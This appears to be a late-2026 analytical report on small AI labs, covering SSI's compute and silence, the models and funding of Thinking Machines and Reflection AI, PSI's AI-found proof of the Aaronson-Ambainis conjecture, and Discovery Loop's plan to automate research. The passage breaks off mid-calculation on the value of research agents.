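He also conceded that much more compute helps a lab build the very best system, especially when all the labs use the same basic method. SSI may be able to prove its method with a fraction of OpenAI's compute if that method really is different, but it would face the full disadvantage of the ninefold gap in compute if the method is a variation on what everyone else is doing.

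In November 2025 Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. In July 2026 he said that it had "research that is worthy of scaling up" and needed a big computer to do so. He may well have been right both times, but the second statement means that saving on chips could only work in the early stage.

Since the interview, the leading labs have kept improving their models, which raises the standard that SSI's eventual model will have to meet. Their progress doesn't refute Sutskever, who expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out."

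### What SSI may be working on

Sutskever has spoken openly about the problem he wants to solve, but not about his solution. He says today's models are much worse than people at generalizing, or applying what they learn to new situations. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours, does nearly as well and will probably have the better career. A model can score highly on hard tests and still introduce a second bug when asked to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

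He told Patel that he has opinions about the machine-learning principle behind human learning but that circumstances prevent him from discussing them. He did describe the result he wants, something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little, learns very quickly and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor.

Anything beyond this is rumor that neither SSI nor Sutskever has confirmed. Globes reports that unnamed experts believe SSI's method is a model that keeps updating its weights (parameters) while it works.

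An ordinary language model stops learning when its training ends. If a user gives it a document, the text goes into its context window, which holds whatever the model can consult while it answers. The weights stay the same, and the information disappears when the conversation ends. A model of the rumored kind would treat the document as new training data and adjust itself while reading:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss on the new text

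The slope shows how the loss changes with each weight. Moving the weights slightly down the slope makes the model better at predicting text like this. Labs already train models with this rule. Applying it after release, to whatever the model encounters during its work, would be new.

According to Globes, earlier models that kept learning while in use lost information they already had, or lost their safety training. The unnamed experts think SSI has solved this, but the article includes no test results. Such a model would also be harder to serve. A company can use one set of weights for all its customers today, but a model that learns from each customer would need separate changes for each, or a safe way to merge the changes.

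The rumor fits what Sutskever has said in public, which makes it plausible but also easy to invent. He had told Patel, a prominent advocate of continual learning, that the idea was important and correct.

If the rumor is true, products matter more to SSI than its founding statement suggests, because a model that learns on the job has to be deployed to learn. Sutskever said that deployment would involve a period of learning by trial and error. He has moved some way from the straight shot and now puts more weight on releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. He still likes the idea of staying out of the "rat race" of the market, but he said that SSI might change its plan if the research takes a long time.

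Another reason Patel gave for releasing early was that airplanes and the Linux operating system became safe mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and fixed them. He could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it. A lab with no users gets neither these corrections nor the revenue.

### The model that did not appear

In the summer of 2026, Gavin Baker, an SSI investor who founded the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI planned to launch its first model in August.

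More hints followed late that month, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just received access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. The same day, the AI commentator Andrew Curran shared what he called unverified rumors that a lab outside the top tier had made a breakthrough in continual learning.

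Globes also cited a post by a senior researcher at the University of Toronto, where Sutskever earned his doctorate. The researcher wrote that he had tried a model from an unnamed, low-profile company, whose answers seemed to reflect everything he had written in 15 years. The model may have been updating its weights, but a very long context window or a good search tool could also explain this, and the company may not have been Safe Superintelligence.

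On August 26, Globes expected a launch by early the following week. No model had appeared by November 25, and FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) reports that another round of rumors in October proved false.

Baker and Casado both work for firms that own part of SSI, so they may know more than outsiders, but they also gain if people think well of the company. SSI never announced a release date, so a plan might have slipped or there might never have been one. Globes also reports estimates that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product, which would give those investors a motive to talk.

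In August FutureSearch put the chance that SSI would publicly release or announce anything in 2026 at 38%. It has since cut this to 3%. (The July announcement with Nvidia evidently doesn't count.) For the period to the end of 2028, it forecasts what SSI's first public release will be:

| First public release by the end of 2028 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing at all | 40% |
| Research paper or demonstration | 30% |
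| Model that outside developers can use | 24% |
| Business or government partnership | 4% |
| Consumer product | 2% |

A simple rule gives a sense of how much of this forecast comes from the silence alone. If something has not happened in *n* periods, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it also won't happen in the next *m* at:

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

By late November, SSI had gone 29 months without a release. Laplace's rule of succession gives about a 3% chance (1 in 31) of a release in the next month, almost exactly FutureSearch's estimate. For the 25 months to the end of 2028, the rule gives a 55% chance (30 in 55) of no release. FutureSearch gives 40%, so its longer forecast assumes that something will change. It cites SSI's coming compute, pressure from investors and Sutskever's comments about gradual release.

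The 3% forecast gives those comments too much weight. FutureSearch calls the interview recent and dates it to July 2026, after the Nvidia deal. It took place in November 2025, when SSI had raised only $3 billion, and a year of silence followed.

### What outsiders can learn from silence

SSI promised at the start not to release anything on the way to superintelligence, so its silence is little evidence of whether its research is succeeding. A lab would publish nothing if it were far ahead and wanted to protect its secret, but also if its ideas had failed and its founder wanted more time.

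Suppose an outsider thinks SSI is equally likely to be succeeding or failing. Suppose also that SSI had a 90% chance of staying silent this long if it is succeeding, and a 98% chance if it is failing. Its silence then lowers the probability that it is succeeding from 50% to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.98), or about 48%. These figures are invented, but the change is small whenever the two chances of silence are similar.

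Silence from SSI would be a worse sign in 2028 than in 2026. Once SSI has ten times the compute and has spent most of its money, it would have strong reasons to show any good results, if only to raise its next round of funding.

The usual tests for a place at the frontier can't be applied to SSI. It has released no model to rank or to use in estimating how many months it trails the leaders, and other labs can't adopt a method they haven't seen. Anthropic's unreleased 2022 version of Claude was a similar case, but the company's later models made its claim about that version easier to believe, and SSI has no later models yet. Sutskever's record, which includes AlexNet, work on the GPT models and the research that led to o1, is a good reason to take his ideas seriously, but he did all of that work at other organizations.

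The best outside evidence about Safe Superintelligence's research comes from Nvidia, which stated that it invested "after obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research." Nvidia employs people who can judge such work, and they looked at it before Nvidia committed billions of dollars.

Nvidia disclosed that it had seen SSI's research before investing, but did not say what it thought of the results. Some reports went further. SiliconANGLE credits Nvidia with saying that SSI had reached significant research milestones, but the announcement contains no such claim. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, infers that Nvidia seems to have confirmed important progress.

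Nvidia also had reasons to invest that were unrelated to the quality of SSI's research. SSI had relied mainly on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and Google's parent Alphabet is one of SSI's investors. 余 points out that the deal moved a famous lab from a competitor's hardware to Nvidia's. SSI and Nvidia will also work together on Nvidia's future chips.

Nvidia may also get much of the money back, since Globes thinks SSI will probably repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If SSI spent the whole $5 billion on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia's gross margin on them was about 70%, the stake would cost Nvidia about $1.5 billion net. Nvidia could then profit even if SSI turned out to be worth much less than $32 billion.

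Nvidia has made similar investments in many other AI labs, so its investment doesn't distinguish SSI from them. The access Nvidia had makes it less likely that SSI has nothing. That access is much weaker evidence that SSI is ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because a chip supplier can profit from a customer that never catches up with those labs.

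## Thinking Machines and Reflection AI: small labs whose models can be measured

Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI are neolabs like Safe Superintelligence, but they have released models that anyone can download and test. Outsiders can therefore estimate how far each lab trails the leaders, in points on an index and, more roughly, in months. Thinking Machines began selling a service less than eight months after its launch. Reflection has sold very little and has spent investors' money building a single large model.

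### Thinking Machines before it had a model

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 (Wheatley, 2026, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access*). Her co-founders included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led much of its early work on reinforcement learning, and Barret Zoph, who had run the tuning of OpenAI's models after their main training.

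In July 2025 Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It had no product at the time. Wikiwand's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that Murati's vote decides any question before the board and that founding shareholders have 100 times the voting power of ordinary ones.

Those rules protect Murati from her investors but can't stop her colleagues from leaving. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Zoph, then chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, another co-founder, went back to OpenAI. Soumith Chintala, who helped create the programming tool that most AI researchers use, replaced Zoph. By November 2026 a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь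 $5 млрд*.

Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Customers use it to fine-tune a model, which means training an already trained model further on their own examples so that it gets better at their particular work. They send the examples and instructions, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own chips.

Tinker uses a method called LoRA, which leaves the original model alone and trains a small correction to it:

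adapted weights = original weights + B × A

B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. If the two tables are 32 numbers wide, together they hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The original weights never change, so many customers can share one copy of a large model, each with their own small tables, and split the cost of the chips that hold it.

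Researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley were among Tinker's first users, according to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*. Paying customers now include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which uses Tinker to make models better at financial tasks (Fortune, 2026).

Thinking Machines' revenue grew quickly from almost nothing. FutureSearch cites press reports from September 2026 that put the yearly rate above $100 million, and estimates $150 million to $250 million for late November. The company has published no figure. OpenAI takes in $200 million in about two days, but few companies have reached a rate of $200 million a year within a year of opening a service to the public.

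For its first nine months, Tinker ran only on models that other organizations had built and given away. Thinking Machines was selling its skill at training, which it could do without a model of its own.

### Inkling

On July 15, 2026, the lab released Inkling, its first model trained from scratch. Like DeepSeek's models, Inkling is a mixture of experts. It has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them for each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, and describes it as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed."

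At the usual six calculations per parameter used per token, Inkling's main training run took about 1.1 × 10^25 calculations, roughly the same as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It would have cost about $28 million at the price and chip speed used to estimate $250 million for a 10^26 run. Varying the assumptions gives a range of $13 million to $62 million, which excludes the reinforcement learning that came afterwards. Still, that is a tiny part of the $2 billion the lab had raised the year before, so the cost of one run of this size can't be what kept Inkling from being better.

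Inkling scored 41 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that July. This made it the best open-weight model from an American lab, three points ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (Artificial Analysis, *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model*, 2026). But the three best models in the world scored between 57 and 60 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026).

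Inkling did fairly badly on a test of factual knowledge. It answered 40% of the questions correctly. On 63% of the rest, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so it was wrong on about 38% of all the questions. Artificial Analysis subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which gave Inkling a score of only +2, though the next best American open-weight model scored −1.

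Inkling did much better at building web apps. On Design Arena, people compare two apps without knowing which model made them. Inkling's rating there was 1257, equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and three points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The top model, Claude Sonnet 5, had 1333. If the ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Inkling's app to the top model's about 39% of the time. Thinking Machines picked this chart for its announcement, so it probably shows Inkling at close to its best.

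The lab also had Inkling fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e," which prompting alone can't reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the test and the training data, ran the job on Tinker and loaded the new weights. The demonstration was partly an advertisement for Tinker, since the lab gives Inkling away and charges for customizing it.

### Reflection AI and Beam

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left DeepMind and founded Reflection AI in early 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo. They spent the first year privately building coding agents. In October 2025 they changed direction and presented the company as an American counterpart to DeepSeek that would build leading models and let anyone download them.

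FutureSearch lists the money behind this plan:

| Date | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $130 million in two rounds | about $545 million |
| October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| March 2026 | about $2.5 billion | $25 billion before the new money |

The total is about $4.6 billion. Reflection grew from roughly 60 people in the fall of 2025 to about 230 the following summer, so it is more than four times the size of Safe Superintelligence. It first planned a model for early 2026, but FutureSearch notes that those targets slipped. Until October, its only product for coders was an agent that ran on other companies' models.

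Reflection released Beam 1.0 on October 16, 2026. Beam is another mixture of experts, and it uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters per token. It is fast. On the list in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, only two of OpenAI's smaller models take less time per task. But it is much less capable than the leading models. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* gives its score as 30, against 54 for fifth place.

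Reflection published a technical report on Beam in November and is already training a larger model. It has also signed agreements with the US Department of Energy, the Pentagon and a South Korean retail group that wants to build a data center. FutureSearch describes all three agreements as memoranda without a price.

### Scores on a single scale

Beam's 30 and Inkling's 41 come from different versions of the index, so they can't be compared. Artificial Analysis changed the index eight times between Inkling's release in July and the end of November. Three of those changes added new tests and dropped old ones, and most of the others only adjusted the grading. Inkling's score fell even though the model didn't change. FutureSearch calculated that its 41 equaled about 25 on a later scale, and Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)* gives the same number.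 Artificial Analysis has since replaced that scale too, and Inkling scores 12 on version 5, according to its *Inkling* page.

One reason for the drop is that several tests no longer give credit for partly correct work, so a model that nearly completes most tasks loses points it used to earn. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that a code change scores zero if it fails any essential check, and that an answer about a long document must meet every criterion.

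This table uses only version 5. The scores for the open-weight models come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* and Inkling's own page. Small revisions to version 5 during November hardly matter here. FutureSearch recorded Beam at 17.7 before one of them and 18 after it.

| Model | Lab | Parameters used per token | Score on index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | not published | 65 |
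| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | not published | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | not published | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 104 billion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | 16 billion | 33 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 17 billion | 31 |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | 23 billion | 18 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 41 billion | 12 |

Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, is the most impressive small-lab result in the table. It scores 19 points more than Inkling did four months earlier and uses less than half as many parameters per token. It is two points behind DeepSeek's model and 34 behind the leader, and no open-weight model from outside China in the table scores higher. The smaller Inkling 2 Mini scores 20.

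The gap looks different on a second test, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which has models do 60 difficult software tasks that call for judgment as well as working code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33.9%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16.7%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 16.1% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 14.1%. Each task is worth about 1.7 percentage points, so Inkling 2 Small is about one task behind Gemini 4 Argon and about 22 behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon isn't Google's best model, but the result suggests that on some kinds of work, Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of everyone else, including companies with far more chips than Thinking Machines.

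### The gap in months

Estimating how many months Inkling trails the leading labs requires finding when one of them first had a model as good. The leaders of late 2025 have scores on version 4.0 of the index, but Inkling's debut score is on version 4.1. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 on version 4.0 when it came out in April and 40 on version 4.1, where Artificial Analysis (2026) found it level with a smaller version of Inkling. If Inkling would also have scored seven points higher on version 4.0, its 41 corresponds to about 48.

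In January 2026 the leaders on version 4.0 were GPT-5.2 with 51, Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Gemini 3 Pro with 48, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Inkling was about eight months behind. This estimate doesn't depend much on the size of the correction. If the change of version lowered the score of a model like Inkling by ten points, its corrected score would match that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December, and the gap would be seven months.

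Second Thoughts estimated the same eight-month gap for Chinese models in the spring. So Thinking Machines, with $2 billion and some of OpenAI's best-known former researchers, first appeared at about the level Chinese labs had already reached.

Beam is harder to place because its score of 18 is on version 5 of the index, where models score lower than they did in the summer. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows the index, reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a small Chinese model, scored 52. It now scores 20, and Inkling went from 41 to 12 over roughly the same changes to the index. Beam's score is three-quarters of the way from Inkling's to Qwen's, which would make it about 49 on the summer scale. Two labs already had models above 50 in early June, so Beam was at least four months behind when it came out in mid-October.

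The true gap is probably longer, because those two labs may have passed 49 well before June. The estimate also relies on open-weight models, which lost ground to the leaders in the move to version 5. A closed model that scores 18 today might therefore have scored less than 49 in the summer, and the leaders would have passed that lower score earlier.

No comparable link exists for Inkling 2 Small, but its gap is very likely shorter than Beam's. It came out only about a month after Beam and scores 13 points higher, and the leaders must have taken some time to gain those 13 points.

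Neither lab meets the top-five test for being at the frontier by any of these estimates. They come closer on the test of months behind, but their lag is about as long as Epoch AI expects it to take for a frontier ability to become freely available anyway. As for invention, no leading lab has visibly adopted a method that either of them published first, though both are young and Thinking Machines publishes a lot of research.

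### How long Reflection's money lasts

Reflection rents chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 campus for roughly $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, according to FutureSearch. The price is believable, since it is about an eighth of what Anthropic pays SpaceX. At $2.25 per chip-hour, that budget would rent about 91,000 H100s, which would use about an eighth of a gigawatt. If half of OpenAI's capacity went to research at the end of 2025, it had seven or eight times as much capacity for research alone.

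The runway follows from a simple division:

$4.6 billion ÷ $1.8 billion a year ≈ 2.6 years

The money would last until early 2029 if Reflection had spent none of it before the rent began in July 2026 and paid only for the Colossus chips after that.

In July Reflection also signed a deal worth about $1 billion with Nebius, another company that rents out chips. Subtracting that leaves $3.6 billion, enough for two years of rent. If each of the 230 staff costs $1 million a year, a modest guess for this field, payroll adds $230 million a year and the money runs out in about 21 months, in the spring of 2028. It will probably run out sooner, because Reflection had also been paying staff and renting computers since 2024.

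Revenue won't do much to change this. FutureSearch's middle forecast is that Reflection will have annualized revenue of $35 million by the end of 2027. A full year at that rate would cover about a week of the Colossus rent.

Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice, so Reflection is committed to only about $450 million at any moment and could make its cash last far longer by giving up most of its chips. But SpaceX also builds its own models, and Reflection could lose its main computer in the middle of a training run if SpaceX found a better use for it.

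Reflection may get help before its money runs out. On October 10 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia, already an investor, was in talks to invest more, buy the company or hire its team. Nobody had reported an outcome by November 25.

### A gigawatt for Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines faces a bigger bill. In March 2026 the lab and Nvidia announced that they would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, and that Nvidia had made "a significant investment" (Thinking Machines Lab (2026)). FutureSearch also reports a deal with Google Cloud worth several billion dollars.

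Renting a gigawatt of computing capacity costs about $14 billion a year at the H100 price, so the lab's first $2 billion would pay for about seven weeks. The chips will presumably arrive in stages, and FutureSearch forecasts 0.9 gigawatts at the end of 2028, with a range from 0.15 to 1.8. Renting even a tenth of a gigawatt would use up $2 billion in about 17 months.

This explains why the lab is raising money again. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks at a valuation of at least $40 billion before the new money, with the venture firm Accel possibly leading the round. In September, Dina's *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (2026) relayed a figure of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. In November the lab was still preparing the round, which Стаценко put at $5 billion. That would pay for the full gigawatt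 for a little over four months.

As with Safe Superintelligence, Nvidia would be funding one of its own customers.

According to Built In, Thinking Machines was reportedly seeking $5 billion at a $50 billion valuation in November 2025, when it had offered Tinker for only a few weeks and had no model of its own. A year later, it had a service bringing in perhaps $200 million a year and the best American open-weight model, yet its reported asking valuation had fallen by $10 billion. The drop may only reflect a cooler market for neolabs, and investors may not agree to an asking price. But the lab also lost three co-founders and a third of its team over roughly that period, and investors in a young lab are mostly paying for its people.

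### Why Thinking Machines sells something

Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion about three months before it launched Tinker and hadn't yet released a model, so it could have gone without a product for at least another year or two. Anthropic and OpenAI both waited longer to launch a product, with much less money.

According to Axios, Thinking Machines is betting that businesses will care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can customize. If so, a lab can earn money while trailing the leaders by eight months, a gap that is ruinous for a company selling a general chatbot. A hedge fund that has trained a model on its own financial work may not mind that a stronger general model exists, provided its own model does better on that work.

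Thinking Machines' bet on customization is risky because the leaders' models also improve at specialized work, and each new generation, even without fine-tuning, may beat a model customized a year earlier. The company must keep its base models close enough to the frontier for fine-tuning to close the gap, which means it has to keep paying for large training runs.

Tinker also suited the lab's founders. Several of them had spent years at OpenAI on the kind of training Tinker sells, and they could offer it immediately using other developers' free models. Giving Inkling away helps Tinker too. Sacra, which analyzes private companies, points out that free weights can bring developers to the paid platform, although a download earns nothing by itself.

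Selling a service doesn't seem to have hurt Thinking Machines' research much. Reflection had more disclosed funding and almost no customers, but there is no sign that this made it faster. Reflection's Beam scores six points more than Thinking Machines' Inkling but came out three months later, so the two labs' first models are about equally good for their time. Thinking Machines then released Inkling 2 Small, which is well ahead of Beam, even after losing many of its people. Two labs are too few to prove anything, and Reflection's next model might reverse the order.

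It is less clear that Tinker helps the lab's research. Running thousands of training jobs for customers must teach the lab something about doing this reliably, and the lab can see from the jobs what customers find lacking in a base model. But at $200 million a year, Tinker's revenue would cover only about 1.4% of the annual rent on a gigawatt of compute, so investors would have to pay for nearly all of it. FutureSearch calls Thinking Machines the neolab most likely to become a great business without ever holding the frontier.

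Thinking Machines didn't need revenue to survive its first years, so it is weak evidence that other labs do. It is better evidence about the next stage, when a lab that wants a gigawatt of compute has to convince somebody that it can eventually pay $14 billion a year. It is hard to see how a lab with nothing to sell could do that.

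## Small teams that build on other companies' models

Thinking Machines sold its skill at training for nine months before it had a large model of its own. A team can also work without ever training one, by borrowing or renting a leading model, building software around it and trying to reach new results in one field. Such a team isn't at the frontier, because it has no model to rank, but it may not need to be there to get those results.

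The best example so far is Physical Superintelligence (PSI), an American startup that builds AI systems for physics research. In November 2026 it announced a proof, found by an Anthropic model, of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since 2008.

### A small company and a famous problem

PSI had a team of nearly 20 physicists, engineers and AI researchers, according to The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, a newsletter post by one of PSI's co-founders. The post predates PSI's main funding announcement, so the company may have grown since. Semafor's *Startup launches AI physics lab to maximize data center efficiency* (2026) reports that PSI came out of stealth in September with $58 million in funding led by Breakthrough Energy Ventures, which Bill Gates founded.

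That is about $3 million per employee, compared with about $160 million at Safe Superintelligence. The whole sum would pay for less than a quarter of a training run of 10^26 calculations, so PSI could not have trained a leading model even if it had wanted to.

PSI does have something to sell. It hopes to help plan the cooling and power for data centers before construction, starting with a large site in Texas. It is also a partner in a project to send a craft to Alpha Centauri. The trip would take at least 70,000 years.

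The best-known quantum speedups depend on patterns. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers, for example, works because a quantum computer can detect a repeating pattern hidden in the problem. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether, without such a pattern, a quantum computer could answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. They thought not, and they showed that this would follow from a conjecture about polynomials.

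After a quantum computer has looked at the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, with a degree of at most 2T and a value between 0 and 1. Each bit has an influence on the polynomial. To calculate it, flip the bit, square the change in the polynomial's value and average over all possible strings. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company's announcement, gives an example with four bits:

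f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping the fourth bit always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit's influence is only 0.01. The first bit matters only when the second is 1, which is half the time, so its influence is half of 0.04, or 0.02. The second bit's influence is also 0.02, for the same reason.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has a fairly large influence, however many bits there are. If so, an ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat until the result hardly varies. It then knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to answer yes. PSI's final version of the theorem is:

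largest influence ≥ (variance ÷ degree)^7

The variance measures how much the polynomial's value changes from string to string. Earlier bounds for polynomials in general shrank exponentially as the degree rose. With the new bound, the ordinary computer's reads grow at most as the eighth power of T. As Swayne (2026) points out in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the theorem limits only the number of reads, not the total computing time. It does not affect Shor's method.

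### What PSI built and what the model did

Turturean (2026) reports in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that he chose the problem and built a harness, which is software that runs many copies of a model and coordinates them. He ran it on PSI's own infrastructure. The copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. AI models produced all the mathematical statements in the paper, and one wrote the first draft, which Turturean edited.

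The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, with an exponent of 22. When PSI asked the system to keep working on open problems, it lowered the exponent to 11 and then to 7, the value in the final theorem.

The proof assigns a weight to every bit of every string, so that flipping any group of bits changes the polynomial by no more than the group's total weight. Agarwal and Ben-David had already shown that these weights need only add up to a small multiple of the degree squared. The main new step is an inequality for yes-or-no functions that guarantees an influential bit if the weights are small for enough strings. To apply it, the proof turns the polynomial into a yes-or-no function that indicates whether its value is above some threshold, then averages over many thresholds.

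The system built on earlier work, as mathematicians do, but it added something substantial. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* that, as far as they know, even a simpler special case of that inequality was new.

Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, accepted both the main theorem and the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original terms. Jim Halverson of PSI also audited the proof. Blanc and his three co-authors, who work at MIT and Stanford, then went through it and wrote a simplified account, with help from Anthropic's public models. Neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) reached the result by a shorter route the same month.

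In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he believed the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had followed it. He also wrote that he didn't know how much the harness had contributed compared with the model inside it.

Whether the harness helped matters a lot for small teams, since it was PSI's part. There is some evidence that it did. OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results on October 6, and this conjecture was not among them (Aaronson, 2026). Aaronson was surprised, because he assumed that OpenAI had tried it. But OpenAI may have spent little effort on it, or its model may have been weaker than Anthropic's at this kind of problem. A proper test would run the same model on the problem without PSI's harness, and a weaker model with it.

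The leaders clearly don't need PSI's harness to solve hard problems. PSI proved one important theorem before they did, but they proved hundreds. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that by late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI had settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

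### What PSI would lose without Anthropic

Anthropic decides who may use a model it hasn't released. If it cut PSI off, PSI would keep its staff, its money, the harness and the theorem. PSI could put a public model in the harness instead, and the best of those are very good. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November. PSI would lose whatever advantage the unreleased model had until a public model caught up, which would probably take some months.

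Losing every commercial model would be much worse. PSI would have to fall back on open-weight models, which nobody could take away, but the best of them trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 19 points. With a model that much weaker, PSI might well fail to find a proof that it could otherwise find in three days.

The supplier could also decide to do the same work itself. Barabander, Fox and Beleuz argue in *Investing in Physical Superintelligence* that specialists can beat the big labs in fields where a smaller, cheaper model is good enough and the specialist has its own way of checking answers. PSI's data-center customers give it measurements from real cooling systems, which it can use to test and improve its AI. The three work for Variant, a fund that owns part of PSI, so they have a reason to want this to be true.

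Their point about checking is the stronger one. PSI's most famous result came from a general model built by one of the big labs, which is little evidence that specialist models do better. But a mathematical proof is the easiest kind of answer to check, since Lean is free and rejects any mistake in the logic. Physics has no equivalent tool. PSI's co-founder Matt Pines told Semafor that the company builds verifiers to catch the AI when it is "extremely confident and completely wrong." If those verifiers work on real cooling systems, PSI has something Anthropic lacks, and it would keep that advantage whichever model it used. The proof of the conjecture doesn't show whether they work, because PSI didn't need them for it.

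### Discovery Loop and Google

Discovery Loop has far more money than PSI and the broader aim of automating research. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. All four came from Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*).

Dean (2026) reports in *Our Seed Round* that investors had put $1.2 billion into the company by early December. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI's for-profit arm, and Radical was an early investor in Cohere, a Canadian company that builds its own models, so both have reason to like small labs. Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested. The company had 43 people, so it had raised about $28 million per person. Dean writes that it already runs experiments on a scale comparable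 to that of much larger organizations, though he gives no figures.

Discovery Loop plans to use frontier AI models and a lot of computing power to propose experiments, run thousands of them in parallel and learn from the results. It will start with machine learning research, using what it finds to improve its own technology. After that it wants to move on to medicine, solar energy and other fields where results can be measured.

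FutureSearch sees Discovery Loop as a consumer of frontier models, with Google as both an investor and its cloud provider. The company could probably survive losing Google's computers. At $2.25 per chip-hour, its $1.2 billion would rent about 60,000 H100s for a year from another provider. But moving a large research system between clouds is slow and unpleasant, especially if it was written for Google's own chips.

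Discovery Loop's need for a strong model is harder to get around. Its first project is to automate machine learning research, which requires AI that is good at that research, and its possible suppliers want to automate the same work. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said so publicly. Discovery Loop would therefore compete with its suppliers from the start, while PSI competes with Anthropic only occasionally.

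FutureSearch also asks whether a company that managed to automate research could use the system itself or would have to sell it to someone who could. Discovery Loop's answer is to be its own first customer. But the $1.2 billion would pay for only about two and a half weeks of the research compute that OpenAI is likely to use in 2026. A very good automated researcher would be worth much more to OpenAI, which can run far more of the experiments it suggests.

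### What research agents are worth to a small team

One of the main problems for small teams is that they can't hire specialists for everything a large company does. A lab with 50 people could give some of that work to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measures how well AI agents do research tasks inside a leading lab. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models.

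A 46% success rate doesn't save 46% of the time, because somebody has to find out which attempts worked. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and a person redoes every failure from scratch. The expected time per task is then:

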